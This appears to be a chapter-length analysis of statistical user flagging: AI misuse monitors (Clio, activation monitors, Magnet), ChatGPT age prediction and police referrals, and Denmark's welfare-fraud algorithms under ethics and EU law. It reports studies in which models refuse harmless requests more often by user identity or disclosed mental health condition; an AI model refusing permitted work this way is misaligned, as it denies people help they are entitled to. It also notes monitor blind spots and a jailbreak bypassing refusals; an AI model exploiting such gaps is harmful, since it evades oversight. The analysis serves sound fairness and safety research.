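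OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also monitors its users. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or get around the rules may lose access. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* describes how OpenAI responds to people who seek child abuse material, with a warning, a possible temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal.

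No AI company appears to have said publicly that it treats rare preferences as a sign of malice. The closest practice is Anthropic's. To investigate severe misuse, it compares signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity with typical usage. This comparison measures unusual activity rather than unusual tastes, but it could still flag a novelist who is rushing to meet a deadline.

### Finding groups of similar conversations

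Anthropic also looks for conversations that resemble each other. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one model summarizes what each conversation is about, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and another model titles each group. When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from such a system, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations.

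When Anthropic looks for misuse, it keeps the small groups and lets a few authorized staff trace the results to accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role play.

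These accounts stood out because they were alike, as did the fake accounts that SynchroTrap caught on Facebook. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It can also group rare topics badly, so a person with an unusual interest might be grouped with people she has little in common with. If some of them were abusing the service, a reviewer would have to notice that she was not. At the time, Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

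Clio also helped Anthropic find honest users whom its other systems had wrongly flagged. A version of Claude rated how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers looked for groups of low-rated conversations that the safety classifiers often flagged. They found job seekers who wanted help with their résumés, programmers with questions about security and networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players listing creatures' combat statistics.

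None of these interests is especially rare. Résumés probably set off the classifiers because they are full of personal details, like a stalker's file on someone. The classifiers also missed some harmful content, such as translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the concern ratings as correct, so this method could not reveal mistakes that the ratings and the classifiers shared.

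This evidence is two years old. Security programming was one of the kinds of use that Anthropic's classifiers misclassified in 2024, but no company appears to have published how many developers it now wrongly flags for using AI in cyberattacks.

### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI uses age prediction to judge ChatGPT users by how old they seem. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about.

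If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and romantic role play, even if the user has given an adult's date of birth. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it isn't confident about a user's age. An adult can lift them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

The system estimates whether an account looks like a minor's, not whether it looks unusual. But like an outlier detector, it has to handle the variety among honest people. For example, a teacher who spends her evenings asking about school algebra may look much like one of her pupils.

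Sherwood News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ChatGPT's age-detection system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the system classifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and objected to giving more personal details to get out of it.

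The missing figure, how often the system mistakes adults for minors, matters because most users are probably adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system recognizes 88 of them. If it also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for minors, 45 of the 133 people it restricts, about a third, will be adults.

### Reports to the police

An adult OpenAI mistakes for a teenager loses some features until she proves her age. A mistaken report to the police could harm a user much more, but failing to report a real threat could lead to deaths.

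In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke the company's rules. OpenAI later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that a human reviewer also considered whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

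OpenAI then lowered its threshold for contacting the police, promising to report credible threats even if the user has not named a target or a time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The suspect turned out to have had a second ChatGPT account, so closing the first had not kept the suspect off the service. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it would have reported the messages to the police under its new rules.

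The new rule may well be better, but this case alone can't establish that. We would also need to know how many people write similar things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI also didn't break the figure down, so we can't tell how many of the referrals concerned real threats. It plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027, which could provide this information.

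Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes the limits, which OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will be more cautious with users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI is also working to apply this caution to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

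A historian who studies mass attacks will lose some useful answers under the general limit, but OpenAI does not treat her as a suspect. The limit for predicted minors is different, because a wrong guess about a user's age will also affect what that user can learn about weapons.

### Monitoring what users ask for

The cyber-misuse monitor that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026 scores conversations on what the user asks for and how the assistant responds. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The monitor is a small network that uses these activations to update a score between 0 and 1 as the conversation goes on. It also stores information from earlier in the conversation, so the same words can get different scores in different conversations. If the score passes a threshold, the service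 can step in before the assistant finishes its answer.

Alfano and colleagues trained the monitor on about a million segments of conversation. Another language model labelled the segments by answering a series of questions about what the rules allow. It left a segment unlabelled when it was unsure of an answer and the possible answers led to different labels. The tests also left out these segments, so they probably excluded some of the hardest cases.

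The table compares the activation monitor with its text-reading rival, at the setting described earlier. Their false alarms matter as much as the harm they catch:

| | Activation monitor | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught in the main test | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests about security flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |

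The activation monitor caught more harm in every test, but it also flagged more harmless use. It flagged about 18 of the 3,217 coding sessions, and the text monitor flagged one. These figures are not strictly comparable because the text monitor judged whole sessions, while the activation monitor scored them continuously.

The monitor also flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding. Alfano and colleagues call the harmless sessions they used for calibration "challenging", and many probably involve legitimate work that looks like an attack. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, could therefore face far more mistaken flags than people who build online shops. Verified access to less restricted models might spare the testers some of these flags.

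The difference greatly affects how often a flag is correct. Suppose one session in a thousand is malicious and the monitor flags 93% of the malicious sessions. About 14% of flags would be correct if honest users resembled the ordinary coders, but less than 2% if they resembled the people in the main test.

In one test session, a user presented destroying billing records as a routine step in closing down a system. The activation monitor flagged the request and the text monitor did not. But administrators sometimes have to wipe old systems, and the conversation may not show whether the person has permission. Reading the model's activations doesn't remove this difficulty, which also arises with the notary and the identity thief.

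Google and OpenAI have similar monitors in development or use. Alfano and colleagues list one for Gemini and one from OpenAI, both from 2026. They note that developers often pair such a monitor with a slower language model that checks its alerts.

### Tracking what users have obtained

Someone can also spread a harmful project over many conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping a record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. For each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks every component as present (1) or absent (0). The user's record V then combines the marks from all her sessions:

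V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Suppose an attack has four components. One of a user's sessions supplies the first and third, recorded as 1010, and another supplies the third and fourth, recorded as 0011. Her combined record is 1011, or three of the four. The system flags a user once her record covers a chosen share of the components of any attack on the experts' list.

Isak and Dressman track output because people can easily lie about their reasons. Magnet ignores what users say they want and how their tastes compare with anyone else's. They tested it on 336 cases against two other detectors that used the same language model:

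| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking at several sessions together. If half of the 336 cases were attacks, Magnet's extra three percentage points of recall amount to only about five more attacks caught, which could be due to chance, and Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless cases. At that rate, on a service where one user in a thousand was malicious, only about 2% of the users it flagged would be malicious.

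Even this may be too favourable, because the harmless cases came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, and did not include professionals who had used an assistant for years. One of Isak and Dressman's examples is a phishing attack, which might require a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. Many web developers will have asked for all three for legitimate reasons. Magnet's record only grows, so an honest developer will collect more of these components the longer she uses the service.

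Magnet therefore needs another way to tell her apart from a criminal, and Isak and Dressman suggest keeping separate measures of intent that a service could combine with Magnet. Magnet can also recognize only attacks that experts have described in advance, and the experiments covered just two. It follows a single user ID, so it would not connect a person's second account with the first. Linking accounts by payment details or device fingerprints could help, but the service would then have to collect and compare more information about everybody.

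Each kind of evidence puts different honest people at risk:

| Evidence | Example | Honest users likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user seems to be | Age prediction | Adults whose hours and topics resemble a teenager's |
| What the user asks for | The activation monitor | People whose work resembles an attack |
| What the user has obtained | Magnet | Long-standing users who needed the same components for honest work |

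An outlier score based on preferences belongs in the first row. The systems in the other two rows also make mistakes, but a user they wrongly flag could at least explain the request or output in question.

### Do assistants refuse some users more often?

A company that never scores its users by identity may still treat them differently, because its assistant's responses depend on the information it has about them. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. Each request followed an introduction in which an invented user mentioned, for example, their age, ethnicity, politics or favourite American football team.

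GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse political requests that clashed with the user's politics:

| | Conservative users refused | Liberal users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for conservative positions | 44% | 76% |
| Requests for liberal positions | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 also inferred users' politics from harmless details that a profile might contain, such as a favorite football team. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more the model treated an invented fan of that team like a conservative (a correlation of 0.42). It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often across several kinds of request.

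When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused younger users more often, which may be reasonable when the user is 14. These results are less reliable than the political ones, because refusal rates for such information also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group. Some of the gaps between groups may therefore come from the wording of the introductions. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the gaps would be smaller in everyday use.

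Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, also measured whether the answers were any good. They told models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as "Muslim" or "senior citizen". For each identity u, they recorded two scores, f(u): the percentage of unsafe requests that the model declined and the percentage of test questions that it answered correctly. They measured bias by how far these scores typically were from the average over all identities, μ:

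bias = √(average of |f(u) − μ|²)

If a model scored 90 and 60 for one user identity, and 94 and 57 for another, its bias would be 2.5. The open models described had biases between 1.63 and 4.76, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also varied with the user's identity. In one example, a model told that the user was Muslim refused to solve an arithmetic problem about renovating and reselling a house, on the grounds that this was illegal.

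The pattern varied by model. Mentioning any identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate but generally made GPT-4o more accurate. Models usually declined more unsafe requests when told that the user was a minor, and tended to decline fewer when told that the user was non-binary. A group can therefore lose protection instead of facing more suspicion, as happened with some languages in content moderation.

Vijjini and colleagues could reduce the bias but not remove it. Preference training that included users' identities lowered one model's bias from 3.60 to 3.17, though the same training without identities already lowered it to 3.27. Telling another model that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity cut its bias from 3.53 to 1.84, but instructions like this often made the model less useful overall.

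### Disclosing a mental health condition

AI agents can remember personal details and use them in later tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested whether one such detail changes what agents will do. Eight agents attempted 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Each task came with either no information about the user, a short biography (a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel), or the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

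The table shows how often six of the agents refused the harmless tasks:

| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

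The agents also completed less of the harmless work. Opus 4.5's average score fell from 59.5% with no biography to 50.7% with the biography and 44.6% with the condition. GPT-5.2's fell from 62.3% to 55.7% and 51.9%, although its refusals hardly rose when the user mentioned the condition.

Much of the change in these results came from the biography, which contains nothing sensitive, so it can't all be attributed to stigma. After Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons, adding the condition to the biography had no statistically reliable effect on any model, for either harmless or harmful tasks. Most of the changes were in the same direction, so there may be a small effect that the experiment could not confirm. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

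The added information generally made agents refuse more harmful tasks too. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of them with no biography, 56.8% with the biography and 61.9% with the condition. But at least the Claude models also refused more harmless tasks when they had this information. The protection was also easy to bypass. When Yildirim added a simple jailbreak, DeepSeek 3.2 refused none of the harmful tasks, whatever information it had about the user.

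### Newer models

These models are no longer the latest, but refusals can still depend on the user's identity. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) paired political questions with invented user biographies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused conservative users 34.6% of the time, about 1.6 times as often as liberal users. Llama 4 Scout also refused conservatives more often. For newer commercial models, the topic made a large difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza.

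How a user reveals her identity can also affect whether an assistant refuses her request. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 706 prompts that Google's Gemma 3 12B refused in some conditions and answered in others. The model refused more often when the user's race was stated and much less often when the prompt was written in a dialect associated with a group, even though the content of the prompts was the same.

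A single word is sometimes enough to make an assistant refuse. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Llama 3 refused to respond to a statement that Judaism was the writer's heritage and identity, on the grounds that it might discriminate against a group. Such cases may be uncommon, since the study found that refusal rates differed between groups by at most about 2% after adjusting for how toxic the prompts about each group were.

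Unequal refusals could also distort a company's monitoring if it treats repeated refusals as a warning sign. Suppose a service reviews every account that has had at least five of its last ten requests refused, and that refusals are independent. At the rates Yildirim found for Opus 4.5 on harmless tasks, a user the model knew nothing about would have a 12% chance of review. A user who had given the biography and mentioned her condition would have a 52% chance for the same requests.

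## When may a person be penalized on a statistical signal?

Any signal short of certainty will count against some people who have done nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about when that is acceptable, and the law sets its own limits. Denmark's checks on welfare recipients are a good test case for both, because a public agency there has used a form of outlier detection to choose people to investigate.

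### Denmark's search for unusual households

The agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays out about 260 billion kroner a year in pensions, child benefits and other support. It combines data from public registers and uses machine learning to choose which recipients to check. Fortune (2024) reported that Amnesty International examined four of the agency's 60 algorithms.

One of them, "Really Single", is used to find people who claim extra payments for single pensioners or single parents while living with a partner. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) explains that the model repeatedly splits the data to find claimants who differ greatly from most others, much as an isolation forest does. Its inputs include income, the size of the home and the number of people living there. Amnesty expects it to pick out people who live alone in a large home or with many others in a small one. Agency officials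 gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat.

Crowded homes are more common in some groups than in others. Amnesty cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived with children and grandchildren, compared with 22% of older people from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. The model therefore probably flags some minorities more often, but Amnesty could not check this because the agency refused to release the data.

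Another algorithm, "Model Abroad", helps find people who have moved away without telling the agency and still collect benefits. It scores each recipient's ties to other countries by their strength relative to other recipients'. The agency then gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

In 2023, 54% of the cases the agency opened with Really Single turned out to be legitimate. That is a precision of about 46%, counting honest errors by claimants as well as fraud. This is far higher than the 7.4% in the earlier example of a service with a million users, but the difference may be due to the base rate. The likelihood ratio would be about 16 if 5% of the single claimants were receiving money they were not entitled to, but only 3.4 if 20% were.

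### The agency's reply and later developments

Two weeks after Amnesty published its findings, the board of Udbetaling Danmark (2024) denied that the agency gives people social scores or profiles them to predict what they will do. It said that the agency uses no sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, and that citizenship is not sensitive. It also said that staff investigate every case by hand, hear the recipient's side and explain how to appeal, and that no algorithm may stop or reduce a benefit.

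The agency told Amnesty that it follows up only on people who have weak ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties elsewhere. Citizenship alone never counts as more than a weak tie. Amnesty answered that any use of foreign ties was discriminatory and that tax residence would be a simpler and less intrusive check.

The agency also defended the scale of its searches. Its check for pensioners abroad automatically excludes 98% of pensioners and ranks the rest by how puzzling staff find their circumstances. The agency opened 351 cases through this check in 2023. The check also led to 36 decisions that year, worth 9.2 million kroner in total, or an average of about 256,000 each. If those decisions came from those cases, roughly nine in ten investigations led to no decision.

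The agency's models could disadvantage ethnic minorities even if, as it says, it holds no data on ethnicity. Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) made the same point about algorithms in general in a press release, *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026). A Danish law article, *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), had already found gender discrimination in the machine learning the agency uses to check child benefits.

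Denmark has not stopped the checks. In *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse*, the employment minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen (2024), forwarded the agency's reply to a parliamentary committee and announced no changes. When a journalist requested the agency's assessment of the risks of six AI-based controls, the agency withheld some of the facts in it, saying they were wrong. The parliamentary ombudsman criticized this secrecy in *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2025), writing that the public must be able to check the facts an authority relied on, including the wrong ones, and asked the agency to reopen the request.

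The legal basis for such systems is still unsettled. Küçüksu and Olsen write that Denmark has no clear general basis for public bodies to use AI on personal data, only separate provisions for particular purposes. A bill that would have created one lapsed in 2026 when the government called an election. The government then circulated a new draft, and Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reports that a security adviser warned that the draft's requirements for human control are too vague. Denmark's Parliamentary Ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) has also asked a municipality whether it knows which criteria and patterns its machine-learning controls rely on. No court appears to have ruled on the agency's models.

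### Accurate generalizations

Frederick Schauer (2003), in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, defends acting on generalizations that are true more often than chance would explain, even when they are false of many individuals. Airlines, for example, retire pilots at a fixed age although many older pilots fly safely. Schauer argues that judging each case on its own evidence also relies on generalizations, as when a court believes an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right.

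The Danish case supports this last point. An official at an organization for older people told Amnesty that pensioners can try to prove they live alone by showing how much electricity or water they use. That evidence is also statistical because it assumes that one person uses less than two, so a caseworker who relied on it instead of the algorithm would still be generalizing.

Schauer's defence applies only to generalizations supported by evidence. Really Single may qualify, though nobody outside the agency can tell how much looking for unusual households improves its precision. A third Danish model, which looks for invented jobs in claims for maternity benefits, is much harder to defend. According to Amnesty, the agency trained it on fewer than about 30 cases, all from 2016. A pattern in so few cases could easily be a coincidence or reflect whom investigators suspected that year.

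Schauer is also wary of using traits such as race even when they are predictive, partly because people tend to give them too much weight. That caution is relevant to foreign ties. The agency tested Model Abroad on cases it had already investigated and found that ties outside the EEA correlated with earlier fraud or control cases. If staff had been quicker to investigate foreigners, the correlation could partly come from the feedback loop described earlier.

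On this view, a user who has rare preferences but has done nothing wrong has no complaint merely because the service used statistics about people like her. But the service must first show that people with rare preferences misuse it more often, and for AI assistants that evidence is still missing. Even a real correlation would not settle what the service may do to her, because that also depends on how much harm to innocent people is acceptable.

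### Treating people as individuals

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Benjamin Eidelson (2015) allows the use of statistics about groups but sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how the person has shaped her own life, and any judgement about her choices must respect her ability to make them for herself.

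Denmark's procedure could meet the first condition when a caseworker hears the recipient's explanation, but that depends on how the caseworker listens. One man in Amnesty's interviews had been married for 46 years when his wife moved into a nursing home because of her disability. The municipality wrote that he should register as separated because they now had different addresses, and he had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married. Amnesty does not say that an algorithm prompted the municipality's letter, so the case is better evidence about the officials' assumptions than about the models.

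The second condition is harder to apply to foreign ties. An agency official told Amnesty that pensioners with foreign citizenship have more reason to move because they have family to go home to. This may well be true on average. But on Eidelson's account, the agency disrespects a pensioner if it treats her as bound to do what others with her passport did and ignores signs that she has chosen to stay. The agency's rule that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad partly protects against that.

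A preference profile consists of the user's own choices, but it doesn't satisfy Eidelson's first condition on its own, because those choices show what she likes and not whether she intends harm. If a service has three years of her conversations and none contains an abusive request, that record is available and relevant. A service that flagged her for rare tastes without considering that record would fail the condition, however detailed its profile was.

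The requirement protects new users less, because a service has no evidence of their individual conduct to weigh. Eidelson's conditions do not forbid the service from relying on a valid statistic until it has such evidence.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the fact that every rule learned from data is wrong for some people, and that nobody can tell in advance which people. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person, even if the rule is accurate on average. When a mistake could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until it is sufficiently confident that she is not.

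They ask three things about a decision: how far the rule takes account of the person's circumstances, how uncertain it remains, and how much harm would follow. More information about a person usually helps with the first but does not always reduce uncertainty. Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's health from the most similar earlier patients. If it also compares height and weight at every age, it describes her better but has fewer similar patients to predict from.

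The same reasoning applies more strongly to outliers, because there are few similar users to compare them with. The service should therefore be less confident in its predictions about a user with a high outlier score.

Cen and Raghavan also distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that nothing could remove at the time. Their extreme example is confining a newborn for life because a model predicts the child will commit murder. No data available at birth could justify this, because so much of what would matter has not happened yet.

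The Danish agency is in an easier position because whether a pensioner lives with a partner is mostly a question about the present, which an investigator can look into. Some uncertainty remains even after an investigation, because the agency's guidelines have no fixed boundary between single and cohabiting, and two people can count as cohabiting without being a couple. Whether a user will misuse an assistant next month is closer to the newborn's case, since the user may not have decided yet.

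A simple formula shows why the same signal can justify a review but not a penalty. Let p be the chance that the person has broken the rules, B the benefit of acting if she has, and C the harm of acting if she has not. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 20. If the harm of a review to an innocent person is 1, the threshold is about 5%. If the harm of losing a benefit or an account is 100, the threshold is about 83%. A flag with a precision of 46%, like Really Single's, would justify a review but not a penalty. A flag that was right 7.4% of the time would barely justify a review.

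These values are invented, and the argument depends on them. Amnesty describes recipients who became anxious when they had to prove that they lived alone. If the harm of a review to an innocent person is set at 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 33%. Cen and Raghavan's right is also stricter than the formula in one respect, because a large enough total benefit to others does not simply outweigh the individual's claim.

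A decision can violate the right even when it is correct. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a judge who refuses a defendant bail. Nobody can show that the defendant would have come to his trial, but others can ask whether the judge had enough reason to think he would not. Similarly, a banned user cannot prove that she would never have caused harm. On this view she doesn't have to, because the service has to show that it took enough care to rule out a harmless explanation, which a rare profile alone could not show.

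### Exclusion by many systems

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) consider decisions made for no good reason, such as when an employer's software rejects an applicant because of a quirk in its training data. They argue that one such decision usually does not wrong the applicant, who can apply elsewhere, but that she is wronged when the same quirk shuts her out of a wide range of opportunities. Cen and Raghavan similarly worry that a popular hiring algorithm could underrate the same person at every company that uses it, whereas human recruiters would make different mistakes.

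Suppose ten services each wrongly exclude 1% of honest users. If they all use the same detector and the same data, the same 1% lose access to all ten. If their mistakes are independent, about 10% lose access to at least one, but only about one in 9,000 loses access to three or more. The average number of exclusions per person is the same in both cases.

If one service wrongly flags someone with rare preferences, others are more likely to do so too, even if different companies built the detectors, because her tastes are probably far from the average on those services as well. Sharing lists of suspicious users would make this worse. Losing one account might do her little harm, but she could end up without any good assistant because of one harmless peculiarity.

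In Denmark a single agency is enough to cause the problem. Udbetaling Danmark describes uniform control throughout the country as an advantage, and it does help with equal treatment. But the agency uses the same registers for several kinds of benefit, and a pensioner it wrongly suspects can't apply to another agency. Her household will probably still look odd in the data next year, so she could be suspected again.

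Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that the same people do not always lose. The agency could choose at random among borderline cases instead of always taking those at the top of its list. It would find somewhat fewer wrongful payments, but it would not investigate the same unusual households every year. Randomness would be a poor remedy for a penalty that needs individual justification, because losing a lottery is not evidence of wrongdoing.

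### European law on flags that lead only to review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a flag even if nobody is penalized. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their preferences, reliability and behaviour. An outlier score calculated from a user's preferences meets that definition. The Danish agency's search probably does too, because the agency denied only that it predicts future behaviour, and the definition also covers analysis of present behaviour. An organization may profile people, but it needs a legal basis, must tell them what it does with their data, and must often consider their objections.

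Stricter rules apply to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. An organization may not process such data without a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU extended this protection to inferences in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required some officials to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the Court treated customers' online pharmacy orders as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

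Preference profiles can reveal such traits indirectly, so processing many of them would require one of the exceptions, whatever the service planned to do with them. A score that indicates only that a user is unusual reveals less, but the service has to process the profile to calculate it. The same restrictions make it harder to collect the group labels needed for fairness corrections.

The rulings also weaken the Danish agency's argument about citizenship without defeating it. Citizenship is not on the list of sensitive data, as the agency says. Amnesty argues that it can reveal ethnic origin, and the Court now treats data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly as sensitive. But citizenship indicates ethnicity much less reliably than a partner's name indicates sexual orientation.

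A neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers welfare and services offered to the public, such a rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at eye level in other districts but at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, because of past tampering. A shopkeeper whom nobody had accused of tampering brought the complaint. The EU Court of Justice found the practice offensive and stigmatizing and left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

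A flag that leads to extra checks could fall under the same rule, but claimants can struggle to prove a link with ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), another Danish case, a finance company asked a customer born in Bosnia, but not his Danish-born partner, for additional identification. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin. Amnesty's figures on extended families would be a better starting point than citizenship, though a court would also want to know how often the model flags each group.

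EU rules against discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation mostly concern employment, so a user flagged for traits linked to these would usually have to rely on national law. A user whose unusual tastes aren't linked to a protected trait has no claim under the directive or any of these other rules.

The strongest precedent against flags that lead only to review is a Dutch ruling on SyRI, a government system that linked data on work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to report people who might be committing fraud. A report imposed no penalty and only allowed the authorities to investigate. But in February 2020 the district court of The Hague held that a report significantly affected a person's private life. It struck down the rules behind SyRI under the European Convention on Human Rights because the government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court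 nor the people concerned could check it. The court also noted a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods.

The Dutch court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim but objected to how little anyone could verify. Its ruling does not bind Danish courts, though Denmark is a party to the same convention. Amnesty obtained documents about the Danish models, but the agency limited Amnesty's access to the central algorithms so that people could not learn to evade them. The convention binds governments directly, but it binds companies, including private platforms, only through national law.

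Amnesty also argues that the Danish models are *social scoring*, which the EU's AI Act bans. The ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics if they lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. It applies to companies as well as governments, and Amnesty counts selection for a fraud investigation as bad treatment. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 partly support both sides. Under them, a welfare agency is doing banned scoring if it estimates fraud from facts with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality, but it may use relevant data that it lawfully collected to pay benefits. Household size is plainly relevant to whether someone lives alone, but the relevance of foreign ties is more debatable.

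Amnesty says the models are at least high-risk systems, even if they are not social scoring. High-risk systems must meet rules on risk management and transparency. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027, and systems that public authorities already use may have until 2030 to comply.

### European law on penalties

Other European rules apply only once the user is affected. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even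 where a human could have made the decision.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score counted as the decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By this reasoning, an outlier score would be an automated decision if reviewers nearly always closed the accounts it flagged.

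Danish caseworkers found more than half of the Really Single cases to be legitimate, which suggests that they are not simply approving whatever the model flags. Stopping a benefit there is therefore probably not a solely automated decision. Choosing whom to investigate is closer to one, but it is unclear whether an investigation alone affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court found a significant effect on private life but did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

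Penalties short of a ban can also fall under Article 22. In 2024 Amsterdam's district court ruled for Danny Mekić, an X user whose posts the platform had automatically made harder to find. The court held that the restriction affected him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply because he used the account for his work.

The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for services that store what users post. If a service removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give her the reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Larger platforms must also give her at least six months to complain, and may not decide the complaint by automation alone. Both duties apply only after a restriction, so a flag that leads only to review triggers neither. A user whom staff examined and cleared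 might never learn of the review unless she asked for her data under the GDPR.

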